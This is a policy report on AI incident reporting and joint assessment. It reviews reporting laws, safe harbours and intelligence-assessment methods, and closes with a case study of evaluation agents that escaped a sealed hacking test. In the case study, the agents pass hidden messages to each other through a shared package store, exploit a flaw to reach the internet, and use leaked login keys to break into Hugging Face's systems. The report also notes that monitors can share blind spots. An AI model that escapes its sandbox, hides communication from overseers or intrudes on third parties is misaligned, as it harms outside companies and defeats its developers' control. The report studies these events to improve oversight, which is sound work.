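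The visa applications show the same pattern. The government had heard about them by about 9 October, at most a few weeks after Anthropic found them. But by then the May application was more than four months old, and the August ones were between five and ten weeks old. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was anything to report. A strict reporting deadline would not have shortened that part of the delay, because such deadlines normally start when the company discovers the incident.

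Better monitoring would have helped, and so might a way for outsiders to contact the lab. In practices published a week later, NIST, NSA and CISA asked labs to create channels through which affected outsiders can report an agent's behaviour. A visa clerk puzzled by 19 incomplete forms could have used one, but would first have had to guess that an AI agent was responsible and work out whose it was.

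The visa case led to the Super Intelligence Force's first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The Force said that notifying the government and repairing the harm were "not optional" and a matter of national security. RMF24 points out that the statement named no penalties, and UA.News reports that nobody explained how the government would monitor compliance. TRT Haber's description of the statement as the first binding message to the industry therefore seems too strong.

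The statement may even have made reporting less attractive. According to RMF24, the Force also expects labs to compensate those harmed and to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. These demands apply both to labs that report and to labs that are caught. If they add 20 to both costs in the earlier example, reporting costs 30, staying silent and being caught costs 60, and the threshold rises from 25% to 50%. To encourage reporting, the Force would have to demand less of labs that report than of labs that are caught.

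OpenAI and other firms were slower, often disclosing agents' breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that voluntary reports have proved insufficient, and wants mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate serious incidents. The record supports that conclusion, although the mandatory rules already in force would have missed the visa applications.

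### What companies tell each other

Frontier Model Forum members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The first is vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak or a way of poisoning training data. The second is threats to their models, including the methods of people trying to steal or manipulate them. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, hacking or autonomous action.

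The first two categories mostly concern outsiders who attack a model, and rival labs all want to stop them. A lab that warns others about a jailbreak admits very little, since the same trick probably works on their models too. The weekend break-in fits the scheme less well. The lab could report under the third category that its agent is good at hacking, but there is no obvious place to report the more useful fact that its own staff left a connection open.

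The Forum's February 2026 progress update describes the scheme but gives no count of warnings exchanged or repairs that followed, so outsiders cannot judge how well the agreement works. The Forum's founding mandate also includes sharing with government and civil society, but the 2025 agreement is between member firms, so a joint assessment body would need its own arrangement to receive any of this material.

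### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that makes developers of the most advanced models report some incidents.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incident": mainly injury, death or catastrophic harm, plus some deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police |
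| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | As amended, close to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incident": serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

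The California law shows why most of the 2026 breakouts fell outside such laws. It covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Its clause on catastrophic risk concerns events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident with twenty incomplete visa forms was far below these thresholds. The deception clause does not apply either, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model deceived Anthropic.

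Even the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet California's threshold, according to state officials cited in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

One notification does not show that the European rule works reliably. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach in June. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers. It wants regulators to interpret the Act in light of its purpose and to strengthen the incentives for voluntary reports. That interpretation could extend the duty to more break-ins, but is unlikely to extend it to near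 misses.

Legislators had reason to set the threshold high, since a law that required a report whenever an agent did something unexpected would produce thousands of reports, most of them trivial. A middle level is hard to define. Congress passed a law on cyber incident reporting for critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That delay is also a reason not to wait for a perfect definition.

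### Safe harbours, and what happened in November

One kind of safe harbour protects the report, so nobody may use the document against the lab, but the hacked software company can still sue with evidence from its own logs. Another kind protects the conduct, which frees the lab from liability for the break-in itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes this second kind as a "carrot" that the government could exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosures. In principle, immunity lets companies be fully open, but it leaves the software company to pay for its own repairs, which is a lot to ask of a business that took no part in the test. Protecting the report alone looks like the better starting point for an assessment body, because the body needs only the lab's explanation.

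The Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November and reportedly urged agencies to limit AI companies' liability for cyber security incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that the companies would report serious ones. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News reported this in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg account that relied on one unnamed official.

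Two other accounts describe relief for the victims of attacks. CNA reported a White House statement that critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fearing legal consequences. The statement listed reporting standards for AI developers separately. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise describes the Force as encouraging regulators to spare companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Geller quotes the reasoning that organisations "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which makes much more sense for a bank that an agent broke into than for the lab that ran the agent.

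The relief therefore probably covers victims, so a lab would be unwise to rely on it. Even by Bloomberg's account, the Force only urged agencies to act, and its advice would not bind a state attorney general or stop a private lawsuit.

Relief for victims could still indirectly encourage labs to report. If the software company no longer fears a fine for weak security, it is more likely to hand over its logs. Someone is then more likely to trace the break-in to the lab, which gives the lab more reason to report first.

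The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that monitor their networks and share information about digital threats, and it includes an exemption from antitrust law. It lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 and was due to expire again in December 2026, according to CNA. CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), from a group that follows up the work of a congressional cyber security commission, found that weaker liability protections had strained trust between companies and government. Renewing the law would be worthwhile, but it would solve only part of the problem for AI. The law protects "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical signs of an intrusion, and may not cover a reasoning trace that shows why an agent strayed from its task.

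Prosecutors could give companies a reason to disclose incidents without waiting for Congress. The Justice Department already has a policy under which a company that promptly discloses its own wrongdoing, cooperates and repairs the damage can avoid charges. Its new AI task force is to write prosecution guidance, which could state how the policy applies when an AI agent breaks in without being told to.

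### What older schemes achieved

Aviation has the best-known safe harbour. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

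The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA receives the reports, because pilots were unlikely to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it passes anything on. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record it, but it waives the penalty for a pilot who filed a report within 10 days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has committed a violation in the previous five years cannot use it. The system has received more than two million reports.

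The waiver gives pilots a reason to report, whereas the safe harbour in the earlier example only made reporting less risky. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may well have seen it. Filing a report takes a few minutes and removes the penalty if the FAA finds out some other way, so even a small chance of discovery makes it worthwhile. An AI scheme could similarly promise lighter treatment to a lab that reports an incident before anyone else raises it.

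The aviation scheme's anonymity would be much harder to copy for AI. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, but only a few labs run advanced agents, so anyone who had followed the news could tell who owned the agent in a report about one that applied for visas. The aviation scheme also excludes accidents. A break-in that harms an outside company is more like a crash than like flying at the wrong altitude, so an AI version of the scheme would suit near misses best.

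Legal protection alone does not keep participants in a sharing scheme. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, set up under the 2015 law, lets companies and agencies automatically exchange technical signs of cyber attacks. In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of participants had fallen by 56%, from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93%. The law's protections were in force throughout. One federal agency that had been a large contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns, and CISA had no proper plan for recruiting and keeping participants.

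An AI scheme with half a dozen labs would be even more vulnerable to one lab leaving. Its reports would be long explanations of rare events that people have to read, instead of a stream of data for machines. Each report would therefore be more valuable, but also take more work to produce. A lab that sends in several and hears nothing back will probably stop reporting.

More reporting can also be useless. After 2001, US states and cities set up fusion centres to pool what local police and federal agencies knew about terrorism. A Senate subcommittee examined 610 draft intelligence reports that officials at the centres had filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The Department of Homeland Security had cancelled 188 of them (31%), often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaching rules that protect civil liberties. Only 94 of the 386 unclassified reports it published (24%) had any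 connection with terrorism.

The department called the inquiry outdated and misleading, and objected that it had ignored the information federal agencies sent to local police. That is a fair complaint about the assessment of the centres as a whole, but it does not show that the reports were useful. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a lab reporting its own agent knows that something happened, while a police officer reporting a suspicious traveller is often guessing. The danger of useless reports is greatest for near misses, where a lab could satisfy a duty to report by sending every blocked tool call.

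### GovAI's proposals

The first two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's brief would require labs to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This requirement would have covered the visa applications, and it would close the largest gap in the California and EU laws. It would also create the fusion-centre problem unless someone decides which near misses matter. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each lab to set its own severity scores and list a common scoring method as future work. Without one, two labs could score the same event differently and only one would report it.

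Two more recommendations would make it riskier to stay silent or omit facts. The first is to attribute agents more reliably, so that a victim or an investigator can tell whose agent was on a server. The second is to specify in law which data developers must preserve. In the earlier example, attribution would make someone more likely to discover the break-in, and preserved records would make someone more likely to find out about June. Both would improve reporting even if penalties stayed the same. Reasoning traces are bulky and sensitive, so labs will object to storing them, but a time limit on storage would address much of that objection.

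GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Its last recommendation would require developers to plan repairs, and someone would check that they carry them out and that other labs learn the lessons. The EU rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons between companies. These two proposals might help keep a scheme going, since labs would get something in return for reporting. But an investigation also makes reporting more burdensome, and a lab whose incident is near the threshold may decide not to report it.

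The remaining proposal is to pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Near misses are probably the best place to start, because they have no victim whose claim a safe harbour might weaken and are the events a lab can most easily keep to itself. A federal pilot could bind the FTC and the Justice Department if both agreed to it, but protection against state officials and private plaintiffs would generally need legislation.

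## How does a joint body turn separate reports into one judgement?

After the weekend break-in, the developer, the software company and two agencies might each give an honest account, and the accounts would still overlap in some places and conflict in others. Somebody has to combine them. Intelligence committees have spent decades turning such material into a text that a busy minister can use. The British and American procedures are well documented, and they treat disagreement differently.

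### The Joint Intelligence Committee

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) consists of senior officials from the intelligence agencies and the main policy departments. An assessment starts with a question, often from a department that has a decision to make, and the wording has a large effect on the answer. If an AI agent entered a company's servers one weekend, a committee asked why it did so might be able to answer confidently from the logs, but those logs could not settle whether the lab can control its agents.

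Analysts on the Assessments Staff then write a draft. They work in the Cabinet Office, on loan from other departments, and use diplomatic and media reports as well as secret intelligence. The Iraq Inquiry, which examined Britain's part in the 2003 war, describes how working-level experts from the departments and agencies then challenge the draft at a meeting called a Current Intelligence Group. Someone is probably most likely to catch a factual mistake at this meeting, because a specialist who knows, for example, that a server's clock ran an hour slow would attend it but not the committee's meeting.

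The committee then reviews and endorses the draft. Today the Joint Intelligence Organisation usually writes the assessments, and its head also chairs the JIC. The chair can go directly to the prime minister but speaks only for the committee. Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC before the Iraq war, told the Inquiry that the chair "doesn't have a separate status, separate from the Committee itself". Without this rule, members would have little reason to compromise on wording, because the chair could give the prime minister a different version in private.

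The JIC aims for a text that all its members accept, and it seldom attaches a formal dissent. Members express remaining doubts through the wording, which a reader may not recognise as doubts.

### The National Intelligence Estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most formal joint judgement that US intelligence agencies produce. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), is responsible for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes these steps:

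1. The Council circulates terms of reference, which define the main issues and say who will draft what.
2. One or more analysts, from ODNI or an agency, write the draft.
3. Senior officials from all the agencies negotiate over the text, which can take a long time.
4. Agencies that still disagree may have their own view recorded, in the text or in a footnote.
5. The heads of the relevant agencies and the Director formally consider the estimate. Once approved, it goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees.

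The law requires the estimate to include alternative views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", so an agency has no absolute right to a footnote. The main conclusions count as the Director's official position even if several agencies dissent.

John McLaughlin, who had been in charge of the estimates as deputy head of the CIA, told the 9/11 Commission's staff that the estimates took a long time to produce and that negotiation watered down their judgements. Senior intelligence officials who reviewed the process in 2004 found that the drafters were usually the same analysts whose earlier papers the estimate drew on, and that they used little outside opinion. An estimate could therefore record agreement without adding any knowledge. A joint AI body would run the same risk if it let the lab's engineers draft the assessment because nobody else understood the transcript.

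Both procedures also assume that the members are judging somebody else. A lab's engineers would need to attend the drafting meeting to explain what the agent did, but the lab should probably not vote on the final text. It could still attach a dissent.

### Words, numbers and confidence

In 1951, US agencies agreed to tell policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior figure in the office that drafted the estimate, recalled the episode in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*. About twenty specialists had worked on the text, and a committee of agency representatives had approved it. When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent put the odds at 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked his colleagues and found that they had agreed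 on the phrase but not on the odds, which they put at anywhere from 20% to 80%.

Intelligence agencies have tried several remedies. In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to an article published by the CIA. Today the US and Britain use fixed phrases that correspond to numerical ranges. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), lists the American phrases, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists the British ones, on a scale called the Probability Yardstick.

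| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
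| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, although the scales look alike. A minister would probably worry more about the second phrase. If American and British institutes issued a joint judgement about an AI agent, they would have to choose one scale or print the number. The British guidance advises against numbers because they make a judgement look more precise than it is. A range such as "55–75%" mostly avoids that problem.

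Both countries state the confidence level separately from the probability. According to the British guidance, the confidence level can also indicate how easily the judgement might change. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or unstable the subject is. They also explain where the uncertainty comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it.

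The distinction between probability and confidence affects what decision-makers should do next. Suppose a joint body puts a 70% probability on a faulty gateway being the main cause of the break-in. If its confidence is low because the lab has not handed over the agent's reasoning traces, the sensible next step is to get them. If it has examined everything and still arrives at 70%, waiting will not help, and the lab should repair the gateway and guard against the other possible causes too.

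Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The combination had confused senior readers, according to the National Intelligence University. A reader could easily take "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is unlikely.

### One source counted three times

A joint body can also miscalculate, even if every report it receives is honest. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) that agents from several labs share a new tendency to break out of tests. Three labs then each report a breakout. Each report is four times as likely if the tendency exists as if it does not, so each one multiplies the odds by 4.

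If the three reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds become 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%. If all three repeat a single source, they count as one report, and the odds are 4 to 9, or about 31%. Partial overlap gives a result in between. For example, if the second and third reports each multiply the odds by only 1.5, the odds are 9 to 9, or 50%.

Incidents at different labs can share a cause without the labs knowing it. For example, one contractor might have built the test environment for three labs and wrongly told every agent that the network was sealed. Anthropic's incidents involved a similar misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. Three breakouts from the contractor's environment are poor evidence that the agents share a dangerous tendency, because the same mistake could have caused all of them. They are much better evidence that the environment is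 faulty, since three different models escaped it. Whether the reports count as independent therefore depends on which question the joint body is trying to answer.

Monitoring models, which labs use to read an agent's reasoning and flag suspicious behaviour, create a similar problem. If three labs use the same model, they will all receive the same kinds of false alarm and miss the same things, so all three may report that nothing happened when something did.

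Secrecy makes overlap between reports harder to find. If an agency hides its source, the joint body may not notice that a second agency has used the same one, and a lab may treat its contractor's name as a commercial secret. The body could keep a confidential register of each report's contractor, test environment, monitoring model and underlying transcript. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) already set a similar requirement within government, where analysts must reference their work fully so that others can audit it.

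Training analysts to reason more carefully may not be enough. In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Karvetski, David Mandel and Daniel Irwin tested two structured methods for weighing evidence and found that neither helped people deal with correlated evidence.

### The origins of COVID-19

American agencies have been assessing the origin of COVID-19 since 2020 and have not reached a common answer, despite having largely the same evidence. President Biden ordered a 90-day review in 2021. According to ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins*, published that August, the agencies judged that China had not developed the virus as a weapon and that its officials had not known about it before the outbreak. They also agreed that natural infection from an animal and a laboratory-related accident were both plausible, but disagreed about which was more likely.

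| Date | Natural origin more likely | Laboratory incident more likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | FBI | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI, Energy Department | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI, Energy Department, CIA | Apparently one |

ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, the longer version of the 2021 assessment, gives the reasons on each side. Analysts who favoured a natural origin pointed out that earlier new diseases had come from animals, and that hunters, farmers and traders had far more contact with animals than a few scientists did. Analysts who favoured a laboratory origin thought that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had handled coronaviruses with inadequate precautions, and noted that the first recorded clusters occurred only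 in Wuhan. They argued that researchers who collected samples around China could have carried the virus into the city. ODNI attributed the split largely to differences in how agencies weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both.

The definitions also affected the result. ODNI's definition of a laboratory-associated incident included infections that researchers caught while collecting animal samples. A scientist who caught a natural virus from a bat in a cave would therefore fall into that category.

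The choice of categories can greatly affect a judgement. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reports that in May 2020, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave "equal weight" to three scenarios: a natural outbreak, the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the escape of a modified one. If equal weight means equal probability, a laboratory accident had a two-thirds chance. It would have had a one-half chance if the analysts had started with two categories, laboratory and nature. A body assessing an AI incident could make the same mistake by listing "the agent misbehaved" as one possible cause, dividing "the network was badly configured" into four, and giving all five equal weight.

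The agencies that changed their judgements did so for different reasons. The Energy Department changed its judgement in 2023 in response to new intelligence, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ProPublica cites. The CIA changed its judgement in January 2025 without new intelligence, Fortune (2025) reported, and officials told CBS News that the agency had reached a low-confidence judgement from the same data.

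The Biden administration had requested the CIA's review, and the Council's memo recording the change is dated 17 January, three days before President Trump's inauguration. The CIA released its finding days after he returned to office, which raised suspicion. The new administration chose when to publish, but that is less serious than changing the analysis. The shift is also less surprising than it looked, because small changes in how analysts weigh old evidence can alter a low-confidence judgement.

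### What the dissents gave readers, and what they cost

Publishing the split kept readers from mistaking a divided view for a settled one. In a single agreed text, the agencies would probably have said only that both origins were plausible. Instead, they gave the reasons on each side and named evidence that could settle the question, such as proof that a Wuhan laboratory had held the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. Later readers could also see which agencies changed position. ODNI (2023) noted that the Energy Department and the FBI favoured a laboratory incident "for different reasons". This detail is useful because two agencies can reach the same conclusion and still disagree about what happened. If two members of an AI body both blamed the AI lab, one because of its network and the other because of how it had trained the agent, the lab would need to know which problem to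 fix.

The most obvious drawback was that the judgement was hard to use. Representative Mike Gallagher said the 2021 summary could have been "three simple words: we don't know" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency’s ‘case’ for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis*). His criticism was reasonable, although "we don't know" was a fair description of the evidence. The wording made the summary harder to interpret. ODNI wrote that most agencies assessed "with low confidence" that the virus "probably" was not genetically engineered, which seems to break its own rule against combining a confidence level with a likelihood. On the main question it used "most likely", which has no range on the official scale and could mean 51% or 90%.

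A list of agencies also encourages readers to count votes. The four agencies and the Council that favoured a natural origin were examining much of the same evidence, so their agreement was worth less than five independent findings, even though five against one looks like a heavy majority. ODNI did not name the agencies in 2021, so the public could not give more weight to those with relevant scientists.

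James Erdman, a CIA officer, claimed under oath in May 2026 that the Council's own position came from a vote among members of its team. He also said that a senior Council officer had admitted that the Council did not normally take an independent position. He accused managers of favouring a natural origin and retaliating against analysts who disagreed. Two Republican senators, Paul and Johnson (2026), forwarded his testimony to the CIA's director. The CIA called it "dishonest political theater". Erdman acknowledged that he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up, and the emails that ODNI released in June 2026 show analysts arguing over several explanations. The claims of retaliation remain unproven, but deciding by vote is a real defect, because an assessment should explain why its authors hold a view and a vote does not.

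Publishing a disagreement did not lead anyone to resolve it, either. In January 2025 the agencies were planning an independent panel of outside experts, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the panel met. According to Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a partisan newsletter article that quotes the document, an October 2023 memo listed the main gaps in the evidence and recorded "No specific action planned" for the first two.

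Outsiders still cannot check much of the reasoning. When ODNI released the two memos in June 2026, it and seven other agencies withheld parts of the text (ODNI, 2026). Hart writes that the censors left in the CIA's conclusion about a research-related incident but blacked out the next sentence, "CIA has low confidence in this judgment", until November. The public already knew the confidence level from news reports, but the case shows a drawback of the two-sentence rule, since someone can remove one sentence and leave the other. In November 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reported that a retired officer disputed ODNI's claim that it could release no more.

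ODNI had already abandoned the balance of its earlier assessments in June. Its 18 June press release, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which accompanied a further set of documents, treats the disputed origin as a fact. Anthony Fauci, the former government health official it accused, has denied misleading Congress. Çebi Demir (2026) noted the next day, in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*, that the agencies had still not reached a definitive conclusion. When an assessment records dissent, a political leader can still announce that one side was right, but readers can see that the announcement goes further than the assessment.

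An AI incident should be easier to settle in one respect, because a lab that keeps its logs and model weights can let investigators rerun the agent, which may decide between two explanations in an afternoon. The agencies thought they would probably need China's cooperation to settle their question, and they had no way to compel it. If the lab deletes its logs and weights, the body could end up permanently split in the same way.

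### How accurate are the judgements?

Nobody can score the COVID-19 assessments because the correct answer is still unknown. Forecasts are easier to check. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had assigned numerical probabilities, so Mandel and Barnes could compare the forecasts with what later happened.

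The forecasts were very good. They explained about 76% of the variation in outcomes, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. The main error was underconfidence. Events that analysts called likely happened more often than the analysts predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. This caution is understandable, but a decision-maker who is given a 75% probability when the evidence supports 90% may wait too long.

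The study has limits. Barnes had directed the unit himself, and a unit that records its probabilities may forecast better than most. The study also tested analysts' forecasts within one organisation, so it cannot show whether a committee of several agencies would have improved those forecasts. No published study seems to have repeated the design with joint assessments.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, tested ways of combining forecasts in a tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to predict events such as elections, treaties and military clashes. The most successful was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned many of them to work under different conditions. Over the first two years they forecast 199 events. Short training in probability improved accuracy,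 as did working in teams rather than alone. When combining the forecasts, the project gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then moved the combined probability further from 50%. According to Tetlock, the combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

Members of the project's teams exchanged information and arguments, then each entered a personal probability, and the organisers combined the numbers. This let the teams benefit from discussion without negotiating a common text or requiring anyone to concede.

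Reports that these amateurs beat professional analysts with access to classified information should be read with more caution. In one comparison of 139 questions, the project's best method was about a third more accurate than a prediction market in which US intelligence analysts traded on the same events. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and concluded that much of the gap came from how the project combined its forecasts. When the amateurs also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts.

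A later study came closer to comparing a combined number with a written assessment. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) asked five analysts to read US intelligence reports and estimate the probability each report implied. A prediction market of intelligence analysts was more accurate than the reports as the five readers interpreted them. Mandel re-examined the data in 2019 and found that the five readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market, and that their estimates of what the reports meant closely followed what they already believed. The market's advantage may therefore reflect how hard the reports were to interpret more than errors in the reports themselves, which is the problem Kent had with "serious possibility".

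Mandel, Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) also found that combining separate judgements helped, in an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. A standard method for comparing hypotheses did not make the analysts who used it more accurate. The researchers then cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaging them across analysts.

### One agreed text or several combined estimates?

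The case for combining estimates by rule is therefore fairly strong when questions have clear answers and many forecasters, as in the tournaments. A joint AI body will have fewer members, and many of its questions will be about causes. Members could average their estimates to get a 73% probability that a gateway was faulty, but they would still need to work out how the agent got through it and what the lab should change. The body also couldn't weight members by their past accuracy until it had judged enough cases to give them a record.

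Rules for combining estimates also have the double-counting problem. Suppose the starting probability is 50% and three members each arrive at 70%. The combined estimate should stay at 70% if they all relied on the same transcript, but rise to about 93% if each had separate evidence of equal strength. An average gives 70% in both cases. Moving the result away from 50%, as the tournament did, would suit the second case but make the estimate overconfident in the first. Even with a formula, someone therefore still has to work out where each member's evidence came from.

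Consensus drafting is better for explaining a judgement. It gives the decision-maker one message, and members arguing over a draft can discover that their reports share a source or that someone misread a log. But the group may settle on whatever wording offends nobody, and members may defer to the most senior person in the room or to the lab that understands the technology best.

A joint AI body could use both private estimates and signed dissents. Each member would write down a probability, its reasons and its sources before the first drafting meeting, then revise the probability afterwards. The chair would publish one explanation with the median and the range, and any member outside the consensus would sign a short dissent stating what evidence would change its mind. The private first estimates would show whether members had agreed or had merely accepted the same wording, and whether the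 discussion had brought in new evidence or had only pressured the minority to agree. This would take perhaps an extra day, which is acceptable when the body is explaining a past break-in. If an agent is still running uncontrolled on someone's servers, the first assessment may have to consist of one analyst's draft and a phone call.

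## What have investigations of AI incidents found, and what did they change?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented AI incident so far. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, published an account, as did Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers. No joint body combined these accounts, so the case is an imperfect test of joint assessment, but it shows what evidence each organisation held and what they learned by comparing it.

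### The warnings OpenAI missed

In early July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the exercises, it meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment and exploit one particular weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag.

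The agents left each other messages in a shared internal store of software packages, then exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. They found login keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to start breaking into the company's systems. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and had downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

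OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. Agents had been leaving messages in the package store since May, and an internal team noticed some of these messages and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying it was unnecessary.

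On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the store offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's developer, JFrog. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents found another way out the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or realise how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings, which seems fair.

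A joint body that received reports of near misses might have heard about the administrator takeover several days before the attack on Hugging Face. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to see it as worth reporting, and the on-call staff had just judged a similar event harmless.

### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

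OpenAI began a separate inquiry on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face login keys among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the keys. Hugging Face had already replaced two that its attacker had taken. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

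Hugging Face therefore had a strong clue before OpenAI called, but the address could also have meant that OpenAI was another victim. The matching keys made that explanation much less likely. Once the companies compared specific evidence, they connected the two inquiries in less than a day. A joint body with both sets of evidence might have made the connection a little sooner, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert.

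| Organisation | Evidence it held | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own system logs, and logs of the agents' actions recovered from a code sandbox | First disclosure, 16 July; technical timeline, late July |
| OpenAI | The models, agents' transcripts and reasoning, the message board, its own alerts since May | Admission of responsibility, 21 July; technical report, 26 August |
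| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, all from OpenAI | Report on the agents' behaviour, 26 August |

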